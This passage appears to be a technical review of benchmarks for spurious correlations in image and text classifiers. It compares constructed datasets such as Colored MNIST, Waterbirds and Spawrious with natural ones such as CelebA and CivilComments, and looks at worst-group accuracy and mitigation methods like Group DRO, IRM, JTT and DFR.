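# Synthetic and naturally occurring spurious correlations in benchmarks with group labels

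## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the two sources of correlation

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but that the makers of a test regard as unreliable. Researchers measure how far classifiers depend on such links with benchmarks, in which the correlation is either created deliberately or already present in existing data. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of lakes, oceans and forests. They put 95% of the waterbirds in the training data against water. They also trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show a blond man, so a network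 can use a person's gender to help predict their hair color.

An experimenter who pastes birds onto backgrounds can choose how strong the correlation is and change it. One who uses celebrity photographs has to accept the correlation already in the collection, but hopes the results will be closer to those on data classifiers are used on in practice. Whether this trade-off is real, and how much it matters, depends on some definitions.

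### Cues, groups and the lowest score

The cue, or spurious attribute, is the property that correlates with the label, such as the background in Waterbirds or gender in CelebA. Correlation strength is how well the cue predicts the label in the training data.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed this usage and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, took the generalisation view and called a correlation spurious when they did not expect it to hold in future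 as it had in the past.

These tests can give conflicting results. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which correlate because the phase of the moon drives both. Each predicts the other well, though neither causes the other. Waterbirds has a milder form of this problem, since real ducks do spend time on water. It is therefore safest to define a cue relative to the benchmark, as the annotated property that the benchmark treats as unreliable, whether or not it should be ignored elsewhere.

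A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and cue value. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A minority group, such as waterbirds on land, is rare in training and has a cue that points to the wrong label. CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, has 16 groups that overlap. Each group pairs a toxicity label with one of eight demographic identities, and one comment can mention several identities.

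Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy that a model reaches on any group of the test set:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{(x,y) \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x) = y]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group $g$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's predicted label for input $x$. Worst-group accuracy is usually reported with average accuracy, which weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives a breakdown for an ordinary network on Waterbirds that shows how much the two can differ.

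| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Average accuracy is 97.3% and worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. The two minority groups contain only 240 of the 4,795 training images, so they have little effect on the average. A network with the same accuracy on the two large groups would still average 93.7% if it misclassified every minority image.

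Worst-group accuracy does not isolate the effect of the spurious cue, though. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and a network may do badly on a rare label whatever the background. Liu and colleagues suspected this when they examined the training images that an early network misclassified. Waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label, were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training data. Low accuracy on waterbirds on land thus probably reflects both the misleading background and the shortage of waterbirds.

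### The training methods

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training data and ignores groups. The other methods below, called mitigation methods, are meant to reduce reliance on the cue. They differ most in how much group information they need and when they need it.

Some methods need a group label for every training example. Reweighting gives errors on rare groups more weight in the loss. Resampling draws examples from rare groups more often, or discards examples from large groups until all groups are the same size. A weaker version balances only the classes and needs no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that class balancing can also help, and Liu and colleagues found that it roughly matched a method with full group information on CivilComments.

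That method was Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues studied in the Waterbirds paper. It minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat{P}_g$ for the training examples of group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weight where the loss is high, and scales each training step by it. There is a catch. A large network can fit every training example, and then no group has any training loss left to reduce. With standard settings on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, Group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

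Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs a different kind of label, which records the environment each training example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the correlation varies between environments. For example, cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. IRM looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. A representation that encodes the pasture should fail because the optimal classifier would differ between countries.

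*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces LISA, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels. The two examples either share a label but come from different domains, or share a domain but have different labels. LISA requires domain labels during training. On Waterbirds, the domain is the background.

Group-inference methods do without group labels in training and guess which examples contradict the cue. JTT ("just train twice"), the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times over. LfF ("learning from failure"), which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Learning from Failure*, trains two networks side by side. A modified loss pushes one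 of them towards the examples it already finds easy, which tend to be those where the cue works. The other gives each example the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f_B$ the deliberately biased network and $f_D$ the one meant for use. The weight approaches 1 where the biased network struggles.

JTT and LfF still rely on some group labels, because Liu and colleagues tuned both methods' settings on a validation set with group labels. Creating such a set requires someone to know what the cue is and label a few hundred examples for it. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF.

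Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses group labels to fit part of the model. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network by ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. They reason that the network has usually learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, but that the last layer gives the background too much weight. They also observe that nearly every method in this literature uses group-labelled data for tuning, and argue that anyone who has such data should use it to fit the model.

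### From invented inputs to data as collected

The pasted bird and the celebrity photograph are two points on a longer range from synthetic to natural data. At the synthetic extreme, all the data are generated. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate their argument with three variables generated by equations, where the first causes the target and the target causes the third. The third variable predicts the target in training, but this prediction fails once an experimenter changes the equation that generates the third variable.

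Colored MNIST is slightly less synthetic, as it adds invented colours to real handwritten digits. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents SpuCoSun, a dataset that combines photographs of real scenes with objects from an image generator, such as golf balls and watermelons. Waterbirds artificially combines real birds with real backgrounds.

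Other datasets contain only real photographs, and their makers control only which ones to include. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals this way, choosing pictures from ImageNet so that expected backgrounds outnumber unexpected ones by 20 to 1 in each class.

CelebA and CivilComments, by contrast, leave the correlation in the collected data unaltered, but researchers still have to choose the label and the cue. Sagawa and colleagues picked blond hair as the label and gender as the cue from the many attributes annotated in CelebA. Their released code lets other researchers pick a different cue.

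Authors use the terms "synthetic", "natural" and "real-world" differently. Nam and colleagues describe Colored MNIST as synthetic, and use "real-world" both for CelebA and for a set of action photographs that they assembled to contain a bias. Kirichenko and colleagues write that Waterbirds is "generated synthetically", but later in the same paper they describe all their benchmarks, including CelebA and CivilComments, as problems "constructed to highlight the effect of spurious features", and keep "natural" for ImageNet. Some writers call composites such as Waterbirds "semi-synthetic". Readers therefore have to check which data a paper means when it reports that a method works on "real-world data".

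This report calls a benchmark "constructed" if its makers set the spurious correlation by colouring, compositing or generating the inputs, and "natural" if the correlation was already in the collected data, although the makers still chose which label and cue to study. Sets such as SpuCoAnimals fit neither description, because they use natural images but their makers chose the correlation strength. The report calls these "selectively sampled".

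### Three kinds of validity and two questions

Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers on failures of evaluation in machine learning and sorted the failures into two categories from measurement theory, internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether a comparison on a single benchmark is sound, with properly tuned baselines and an adequate test set. External validity is how far a result on the benchmark holds for other data and uses. A further notion, convergent validity, means that measures of the same thing give similar results. If Waterbirds and CelebA both measure robustness to spurious cues, a method that does well on one should tend to do well on the other.

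Internal validity is already doubtful on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for Group DRO and 88.0% for sampling the groups equally. Joshi and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, found the opposite order, with 85.7% for Group DRO and 88.1% for nearly the same kind of balanced sampling. Results for plain ERM differed even more, from 60.0% in one of the runs by Sagawa and colleagues to 80.1% in those by Joshi and colleagues. Differences in tuning are the most likely cause.

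The first of the two questions is whether controlling the correlation reduces external validity. Control does make results easier to interpret. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun whose images match in everything except how varied the cue is, so a difference in results has one obvious explanation. To study the effect of having more groups and classes, however, they had to compare existing datasets that differ in many ways at once, and they conceded that a controlled experiment was impossible.

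Control over the data also helps at test time. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could include as many waterbirds on land as on water in the test set. They could not create more blond men for CelebA. However, a synthetic cue may be simpler or cleaner than those in ordinary data. Natural benchmarks do not automatically have external validity either, since few people need a classifier for celebrity hair colour.

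The other question is whether the methods that rank highest on constructed data also rank highest on natural data. Its answer can differ from that of the first question. A constructed benchmark might exaggerate every method's gain and still rank the best method first, which is all that somebody choosing a method needs, or it might show plausible gains but rank the wrong method first. Comparing rankings also requires accounting for the noise within each benchmark. If Group DRO and balanced sampling can switch order on Waterbirds alone, then a switch between Waterbirds and CelebA is weak evidence that the source of the correlation caused it.

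## How Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and later constructed benchmarks fix the correlation

In a constructed benchmark, a rule sets how often the cue matches the label. From this rule, one can calculate the score of a classifier that uses only the cue, and of one that uses only the property that defines the class, without training a network. Comparing a trained network's score with these two makes it much easier to interpret.

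### The arithmetic of Colored MNIST

MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class task with this recipe:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Pick the colour that goes with the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, and swap it for the other colour with probability $p$.
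4. Colour the digit.

They set $p$ to 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the recipe, lists 30,000 images for each training environment and 10,000 for the test. The expected scores follow directly:

| Classifier | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
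| Uses only shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In Colored MNIST, a network that identifies every digit perfectly from its shape always scores 75%, because a quarter of the labels no longer match the digit.

Using colour and shape together does not improve training accuracy. Over the two training environments combined, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. The most accurate classifier for the training data therefore ignores the digit's shape, scoring 85% in training but only 10% in the test.

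Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM networks averaged 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, slightly above the 85% and 10% that colour alone would give. IRM averaged 70.8% and 66.9%, and networks that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. No rule based on colour and shape can beat 85% on new images of the same kind as the training images, so the ERM training score suggests that the networks memorised some individual images. In the test, following the shape wherever it disagrees with the colour would raise accuracy from 10% to 75%, so a score of 17.1% suggests that the ERM networks followed the shape in about one in nine of those cases.

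The label noise is essential to the design. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, so relying on shape would minimize the error in ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this indirectly in the dialogue that ends their paper, where one speaker argues that ERM does well when some classifier has zero error in every environment. The speakers also think that labels from human annotators often come close to this condition. Colored MNIST is therefore unusual because shape, the reliable property, predicts the label less well than color does. In most photograph collections the object largely determines the label, so a network's reliance on the background must have some other cause, such as the background being easier to learn.

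The training data shows that colour is the unreliable property only when the environments are compared. The colour's agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between them, while the shape's stays at 75%. IRM is designed to use this difference, which is lost when the environments are combined. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments with the roles reversed, where the colour is the stable property and the digit is the misleading one. The same kind of picture can therefore serve for either task, and which property is misleading depends entirely on how the labels and colours are assigned.

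The simplicity of the data also limits what Colored MNIST can test. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that a Colored MNIST image contains no information beyond the digit's shape and one colour. Everything else is constant across environments, including how common each digit is. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this would, in principle, let a rival family of methods succeed. Those methods make the network's outputs for each label similar across environments, and they would fail if one environment had more sevens than another. A good score on Colored MNIST therefore doesn't show whether a method would still work if digit frequencies differed between environments.

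### One name, several datasets

Later papers have changed nearly every part of the Colored MNIST setup. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) keeps the 25% noise but changes the task to classifying digits as even or odd. *When is invariance useful* treats the noise and the colour-flip rate as free parameters. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gives each label two possible colours, and in one version mixes them 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM on that data, although a greyscale network worked perfectly.

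Other benchmarks place the cue outside the digit. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) puts a small blue square in the corner of 99% of the images of digits 0 to 4 and 1% of the images of digits 5 to 9. One of its two test sets reverses the pattern completely, so that only the digits 5 to 9 have the square.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Colored MNIST called ColorMNIST, which has 30,000 training images and four correlation strengths from 80% to 99%. It also reports worst-group accuracy, which Arjovsky and colleagues did not. ERM reached 30.9% at the 80% setting, and 3.4% on the dataset that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) calls CMNIST. Group DRO scored 73.1% in both papers,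 and both cite Arjovsky and colleagues as the source of the data.

Label noise probably explains much of the agreement on Group DRO. If all four groups count equally, colour carries no information about the label and the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time, so no method can be expected to exceed 75% in its worst group. In Park and colleagues' comparison at the 80% setting, Group DRO, resampling and three other methods all scored between 72.2% and 73.6%. Because these scores are all within three points of the limit, their order is little evidence that one method is better than another.

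Methods with nearly equal worst-group accuracy on the standard test can perform very differently when the test images change. Jo and colleagues rotated the test images of one minority group by 90 degrees and left the training images upright. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.9%, and LISA's fell from 73.3% to 42.9%. Results varied considerably between runs, but the resulting 23-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. It could not have shown up on the standard test, where minority images differ from the training images only in how common they are.

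### How Waterbirds fixes the background

Sagawa and colleagues took the bird images for Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with species labels and masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird. They labeled 11 kinds of seabird, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and six other kinds, such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

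In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background, which gives the group sizes listed earlier. A classifier that uses only the background labels 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly.

In the test set, half of each class is on land and half on water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists 642 waterbirds on each background. The test set has 5,794 images in total, so there are 2,255 landbirds on each background. The classifier that scored 95% in training scores 50% here and misclassifies every image in the two minority groups.

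The classes remain unbalanced. Landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so a classifier that always answers "landbird" has higher average accuracy than one that predicts from the background.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds also depends on how the groups are weighted. If each group is weighted by its share of the training set, a classifier that uses only the background would still average 95% on the test set. The ERM network whose group accuracies appear in the table in the previous section averages 97.3% with these weights, but about 86% if every test image counts equally. The difference in weighting probably explains why Park and colleagues list an average of 84.1% for ERM on Waterbirds while Jo and colleagues list 97.3%.

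### What control over the images secures

The most obvious benefit of constructing the correlation is that the spurious cue is known. Whoever assigns the backgrounds can make sure that landbirds on water have the same mix of species and poses as landbirds on land. Any difference in accuracy between those groups must then come from the background or from chance. In CelebA, where the correlation occurs naturally, blond men and blond women may also differ in age, lighting, hairstyle and much else, so a difference in accuracy between them may have other causes than gender.

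The strength of the correlation is also known, and the released code lets other researchers change it.

The third benefit is a more precise estimate of accuracy on the rare groups. If the test set had the same 95:5 split as the training set, it would contain about 64 waterbirds on land. For a network that classifies 75% of them correctly, the standard error would be 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the actual 642 images. Sagawa and colleagues' results show this difference. The standard deviation of ERM's worst-group accuracy was 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA, whose test set has only 180 blond men.

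Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set too, to make the choice of training settings more stable. They warned that a validation set in practice would often be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder. As a result of the balancing, the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, and some methods now train on it.

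DFR is one of these methods. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer as DFR does but balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels at that step. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.6%, close to the 92.4% for their version of DFR. On CelebA, where the validation data have the same skew as the training data, it gave 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR. Group labels seem unnecessary on Waterbirds largely because its creators had already used them to balance the validation set.

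### Properties that nobody intended

Pasting a bird onto a new background in Waterbirds can leave mismatched lighting, a bird far too large for the trees behind it, or a visible edge around the cut-out. Images in all four groups are composites, so a visible edge does not indicate the label. But it might simplify the task by making the bird easier to separate from the background than in an ordinary photograph.

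A loosely drawn mask would be more serious, because it would include a rim of the original photograph around the bird. For a waterbird, that rim would often show water, giving the network an extra cue to the right label even when the new background is a forest. Accuracy on minority groups would then be too high. Group accuracies alone cannot show how large either effect is. Later composites such as UrbanCars, which has two cues in each picture, could have the same problems.

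The errors in the bird labels are better documented. Jo and colleagues report that three species labelled as waterbirds are in fact landbirds, and credit Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues with finding the mistake. Similar species names seem to have caused the confusion. The mistake affected Jo and colleagues' comparison of the original Waterbirds with a harder version they had made, in which the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on the harder version but only 90.6% on the original. After they corrected the original's labels, its accuracy there rose to 94.1%, above its score on the harder version.

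That is a gain of 3.5 points from correcting the labels of three species, and it removes more than a third of Group DRO's errors in its worst group. The five methods in Jo and colleagues' table that use group labels in training all scored between 89.2% and 90.8% on the original data, so the label errors matter more than the choice between those methods. Many researchers still use the uncorrected labels. LaBonte and colleagues knew about the errors but kept them to allow a fair comparison with earlier work, which is sensible for each paper but means the errors persist.

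Results on Waterbirds may not carry over to tasks where pretraining has taught the network little about the objects in question. Sagawa, LaBonte, Park and their colleagues all start from pretrained networks, usually trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network may have been trained on a test bird in its original surroundings before it is trained on Waterbirds. ImageNet's classes also include many bird species, so the network has already learned a lot about birds, and the training methods mostly have to make it use that knowledge.

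The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, covering 17 kinds of bird, or about three images for each. Sagawa and colleagues found clear signs of this shortage when they trained a network with Group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights. The network learned to classify the training images in this group, but its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on the group's test images. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point.

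They responded by adding a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the experimenter tunes. The added term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the smallest group is about 25 times as large. Waterbirds therefore partly measures how well a method learns from very few examples, which is different from ignoring a background.

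When the total number of images is fixed, strengthening the correlation also shrinks the smallest group. In Park and colleagues' ColorMNIST, raising the correlation from 80% to 99% reduces that group from 3,002 images to 138. A drop in accuracy at 99% could come from the stronger correlation, the smaller group, or both.

### Spawrious and generated photographs

Image generators can replace cutting and pasting. SpuCoSun uses one for its objects, and Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used one for whole pictures in *Spawrious*. Their images show four breeds of dog (bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis) in six kinds of place (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They filled in a template with the breed, place, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave the resulting descriptions to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. A second model captioned each picture, and they kept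 only those whose captions contained the important keywords, such as "dog". The finished set has 152,064 images.

This solves several of the problems with Waterbirds. There are no cut-outs, all the breeds are equally common, and the supply of images is practically unlimited. Having four classes also makes errors more informative. Waterbirds has only two, so a misclassified landbird is always labeled a waterbird, whatever the reason for the error. With four breeds, Lynch and colleagues found that networks misclassified bulldogs in the mountains as dachshunds when the training data had shown dachshunds in the mountains.

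Spawrious has two types of correlation. In the one-to-one type, each dog breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a background that all four breeds share. In the hard version, for example, bulldogs are mostly in the jungle in the training set and always in the mountains in the test set. A classifier that used only the background would get over 90% of those training images right and none of the test images.

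The many-to-many type ties pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the easy version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt and in the jungle in training, and Labradors and corgis only on snow and beaches. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. A classifier that uses only the background can narrow the answer down to two breeds, so its accuracy is at most 50% over the combined training data, and again 0% in the test. The training data has no minority groups, so a method that gives more weight to images that contradict the cue would have no such images to use.

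Each type comes in easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in which breeds appear with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues tried random combinations and set the levels by how well an ERM network did on them. They offer no theoretical explanation of why some combinations are harder, and the order of difficulty does not hold for every network. On the many-to-many versions, a ResNet-18 trained with ERM scored 51.4% on medium and 47.0% on hard, while the larger ResNet-50 scored 53.1% on medium and 58.7% on hard. Choosing levels this way may also be unfair to ERM, since a combination on which it did badly by chance is more likely to be labeled "hard".

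The table shows average test accuracy over the six versions for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 60.57% | 71.94% |
| ERM | 63.09% | 70.16% |
| Group DRO | 63.53% | 72.56% |
| CausIRL | 70.52% | 77.20% |
| CORAL | 70.75% | 77.46% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.93% | 70.20% |

CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE train a network to have statistically similar internal features across environments. CORAL, for instance, penalises differences in their means and covariances. With the smaller network, these three methods lead by about seven points or more. Group DRO barely beats ERM, and on the easy and hard one-to-one versions it does worse. With the larger network, CORAL still does well, but MMD-AAE falls from first place to a tie with ERM, so its lead evidently depends on the network.

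This result is not directly comparable to Group DRO's gain of more than 25 points over ERM on Waterbirds, because the two tests define groups differently. On Waterbirds, a group combines a label with a background. Lynch and colleagues took their code from DomainBed, an earlier benchmark suite whose version of Group DRO treats each training environment as a group. In the one-to-one versions of Spawrious, the background is a good predictor in both environments, so improving the worse of the two does little to reduce the network's reliance on the background.

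Tuning also differed. Lynch and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on data like the training data, where every method scored 98% to 99%, rather than on a validation set with balanced groups. The results are therefore good evidence that Group DRO needs the right groups, but only weak evidence of how well it would do on generated images if it had them.

### Whether photorealism answers the objection

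Lynch and colleagues wanted realistic images for Spawrious because networks are known to react differently to cartoons and corrupted pictures, which could distort a comparison of methods. They also thought Colored MNIST was too simple to represent correlations with complex backgrounds. The pictures in Spawrious avoid the artificial look that others have complained about, at least to a human viewer.

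Generated images make a benchmark more realistic but reduce the control that justified constructing it. Every picture comes from the same model, which has its own quirks, and the same prompt template, which specifies a close-up with "cinematic lighting". The label is the breed named in the prompt. A filter that looks for "dog" in a caption will catch a picture without a dog, but it may well keep a Labrador that the generator drew in place of a bulldog. The generator may also draw bulldogs differently in snow than on a beach, in which case the groups differ in more than background. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the same cut-out can go onto either background unchanged.

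Pretraining also remains a problem, because a network that starts from ImageNet weights has already learned a good deal about distinguishing dog breeds. ImageNet contains so many breeds that researchers have made a separate benchmark from them.

Realistic images can still contain an unrealistic correlation. In the hard one-to-one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one environment are in the jungle, the remaining 3% are on a beach, and every bulldog in the test set is in the mountains. Collected photographs are unlikely to follow such a tidy pattern, or to reverse it so completely. Lynch and colleagues could easily generate a weaker and messier correlation by changing the proportions, but they would need measurements from collected data to choose realistic ones.

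## What the correlations in CelebA and CivilComments look like

Nobody set the group proportions in CelebA and CivilComments. In both datasets, the cue is a much weaker predictor of the label than in Waterbirds, and one class is rare whatever the cue. Ordinary networks still do badly on some groups, and the group sizes explain a good part of this.

### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

The hair-colour task divides CelebA's training photographs as follows:

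| | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24.2% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2.0% |

Women are about twelve times as likely as men to have the label "blond". That sounds like a strong link, but the correlation coefficient is modest. For two yes-or-no variables it is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where $a$ is the number of blond women, $b$ blond men, $c$ non-blond women and $d$ non-blond men. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 means that each variable determines the other. CelebA's value is 0.31, and the same calculation gives 0.87 for Waterbirds.

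In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the class correctly for 95% of the training images. The equivalent rule for CelebA, that women are blond and men are not, is right for only 55.1%, because most of the women are not blond either. The best prediction from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, which is right for 85.1%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) points out that the more likely class in Waterbirds depends on the background, whereas in CelebA it is "not blond" for both genders.

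The correlation is also asymmetric: women make up 94.3% of the blond people and 51.7% of the others, whereas the two classes in Waterbirds are equally skewed. Being a man is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, but being a woman is only weak evidence for it. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes networks as learning "male" as a predictor of "not blond". CelebA also has only one minority group, blond men, because non-blond women are the largest group even though they too go against the correlation.

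### Why networks still fail on blond men

If gender never changes the best guess, it may seem odd that ERM networks get only about 41% of blond men right. But a network also sees the hair, and gender affects how clear the hair has to be before "blond" becomes the better answer. By Bayes' rule, "blond" is more probable when

$$\frac{p(\text{photo} \mid \text{blond, gender})}{p(\text{photo} \mid \text{not blond, gender})} > \frac{n(\text{not blond, gender})}{n(\text{blond, gender})}$$

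where $n$ counts training images. The right-hand side is 3.1 for women and 48.2 for men. Suppose a photograph shows hair in poor light, and its appearance is ten times as common among blond people as among others of the same gender. The more probable answer is then "blond" for a woman and "not blond" for a man.

A network that minimises average error will therefore misclassify some blond men, however well it judges hair. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) point out more generally in *Beyond Invariance* that a "spurious" cue can carry useful information when the input is ambiguous, much as a doctor should consider how common a disease is when reading a positive test.

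The threshold of 48.2 for men is partly due to the overall rarity of blond people. There are 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, so even a classifier that ignored gender would need a ratio above 5.7. Giving both classes equal weight in training removes this imbalance and lowers the thresholds to 0.5 for women and 8.4 for men, but the threshold for men is still 15 times as high. Equal weighting even raises the correlation coefficient, from 0.31 to 0.48, because it gives more weight to blond people, who are nearly all women.

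Class imbalance explains more of the problem for some labels than for others. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (2021) trained networks on many CelebA labels with gender as the cue. Weighting the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 53.6% for blond hair, but from 36.6% to 85.4% for pale skin, close to the 87.7% that Group DRO reached. Most of the apparent reliance on gender for pale skin was therefore probably due to the rarity of the label.

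### Identity mentions in CivilComments

The comments come from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators rated each comment's toxicity, though some comments had more than a hundred raters. For about 450,000 comments, annotators also recorded which genders, religions, races and other identities the text referred to.

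*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, turned these comments into the version that most researchers use. It labels a comment as toxic, or as mentioning an identity, if most of its annotators said so. There are 269,038 training comments and 133,782 test comments, and all comments on the same article are in the same split. The cue is the identity a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it.

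The table sorts the eight identities by how often test comments that mention them are toxic. The accuracies are for models that the WILDS team trained with Group DRO on only two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments, to balance their losses.

| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic | Accuracy on toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
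| White | 7,969 | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 14,295 | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 16,449 | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

In the test set, 11.4% of comments are toxic. The rate is nearly three times as high among comments that mention Black people but slightly lower among those that mention Christians, so the eight cues do not all correlate with toxicity in the same direction.

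The higher a group's toxicity rate, the lower the accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention it. The only exceptions are "male" and "other religions", which are out of order but have nearly equal rates. Toxic comments that mention Christians, the group with the lowest toxicity rate, have the lowest accuracy in the table. This pattern would be expected if the models treated a mention of a group as evidence about toxicity.

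*WILDS* warns that annotators may disagree more about comments on some identities. This would lower accuracy even for a model that ignored the mentions, so lower accuracy on these comments doesn't prove that a model relies on them. Training a model only on comments that mention Black people would help check this, but they make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model.

The group with the lowest accuracy also depends on the model. In the WILDS experiments, ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. It did poorly on toxic comments, with an accuracy of 57.4% on those that mention other religions. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the lowest accuracy was 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore mean that a model leaves abuse online or that it removes harmless comments.

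### Sixteen groups or four

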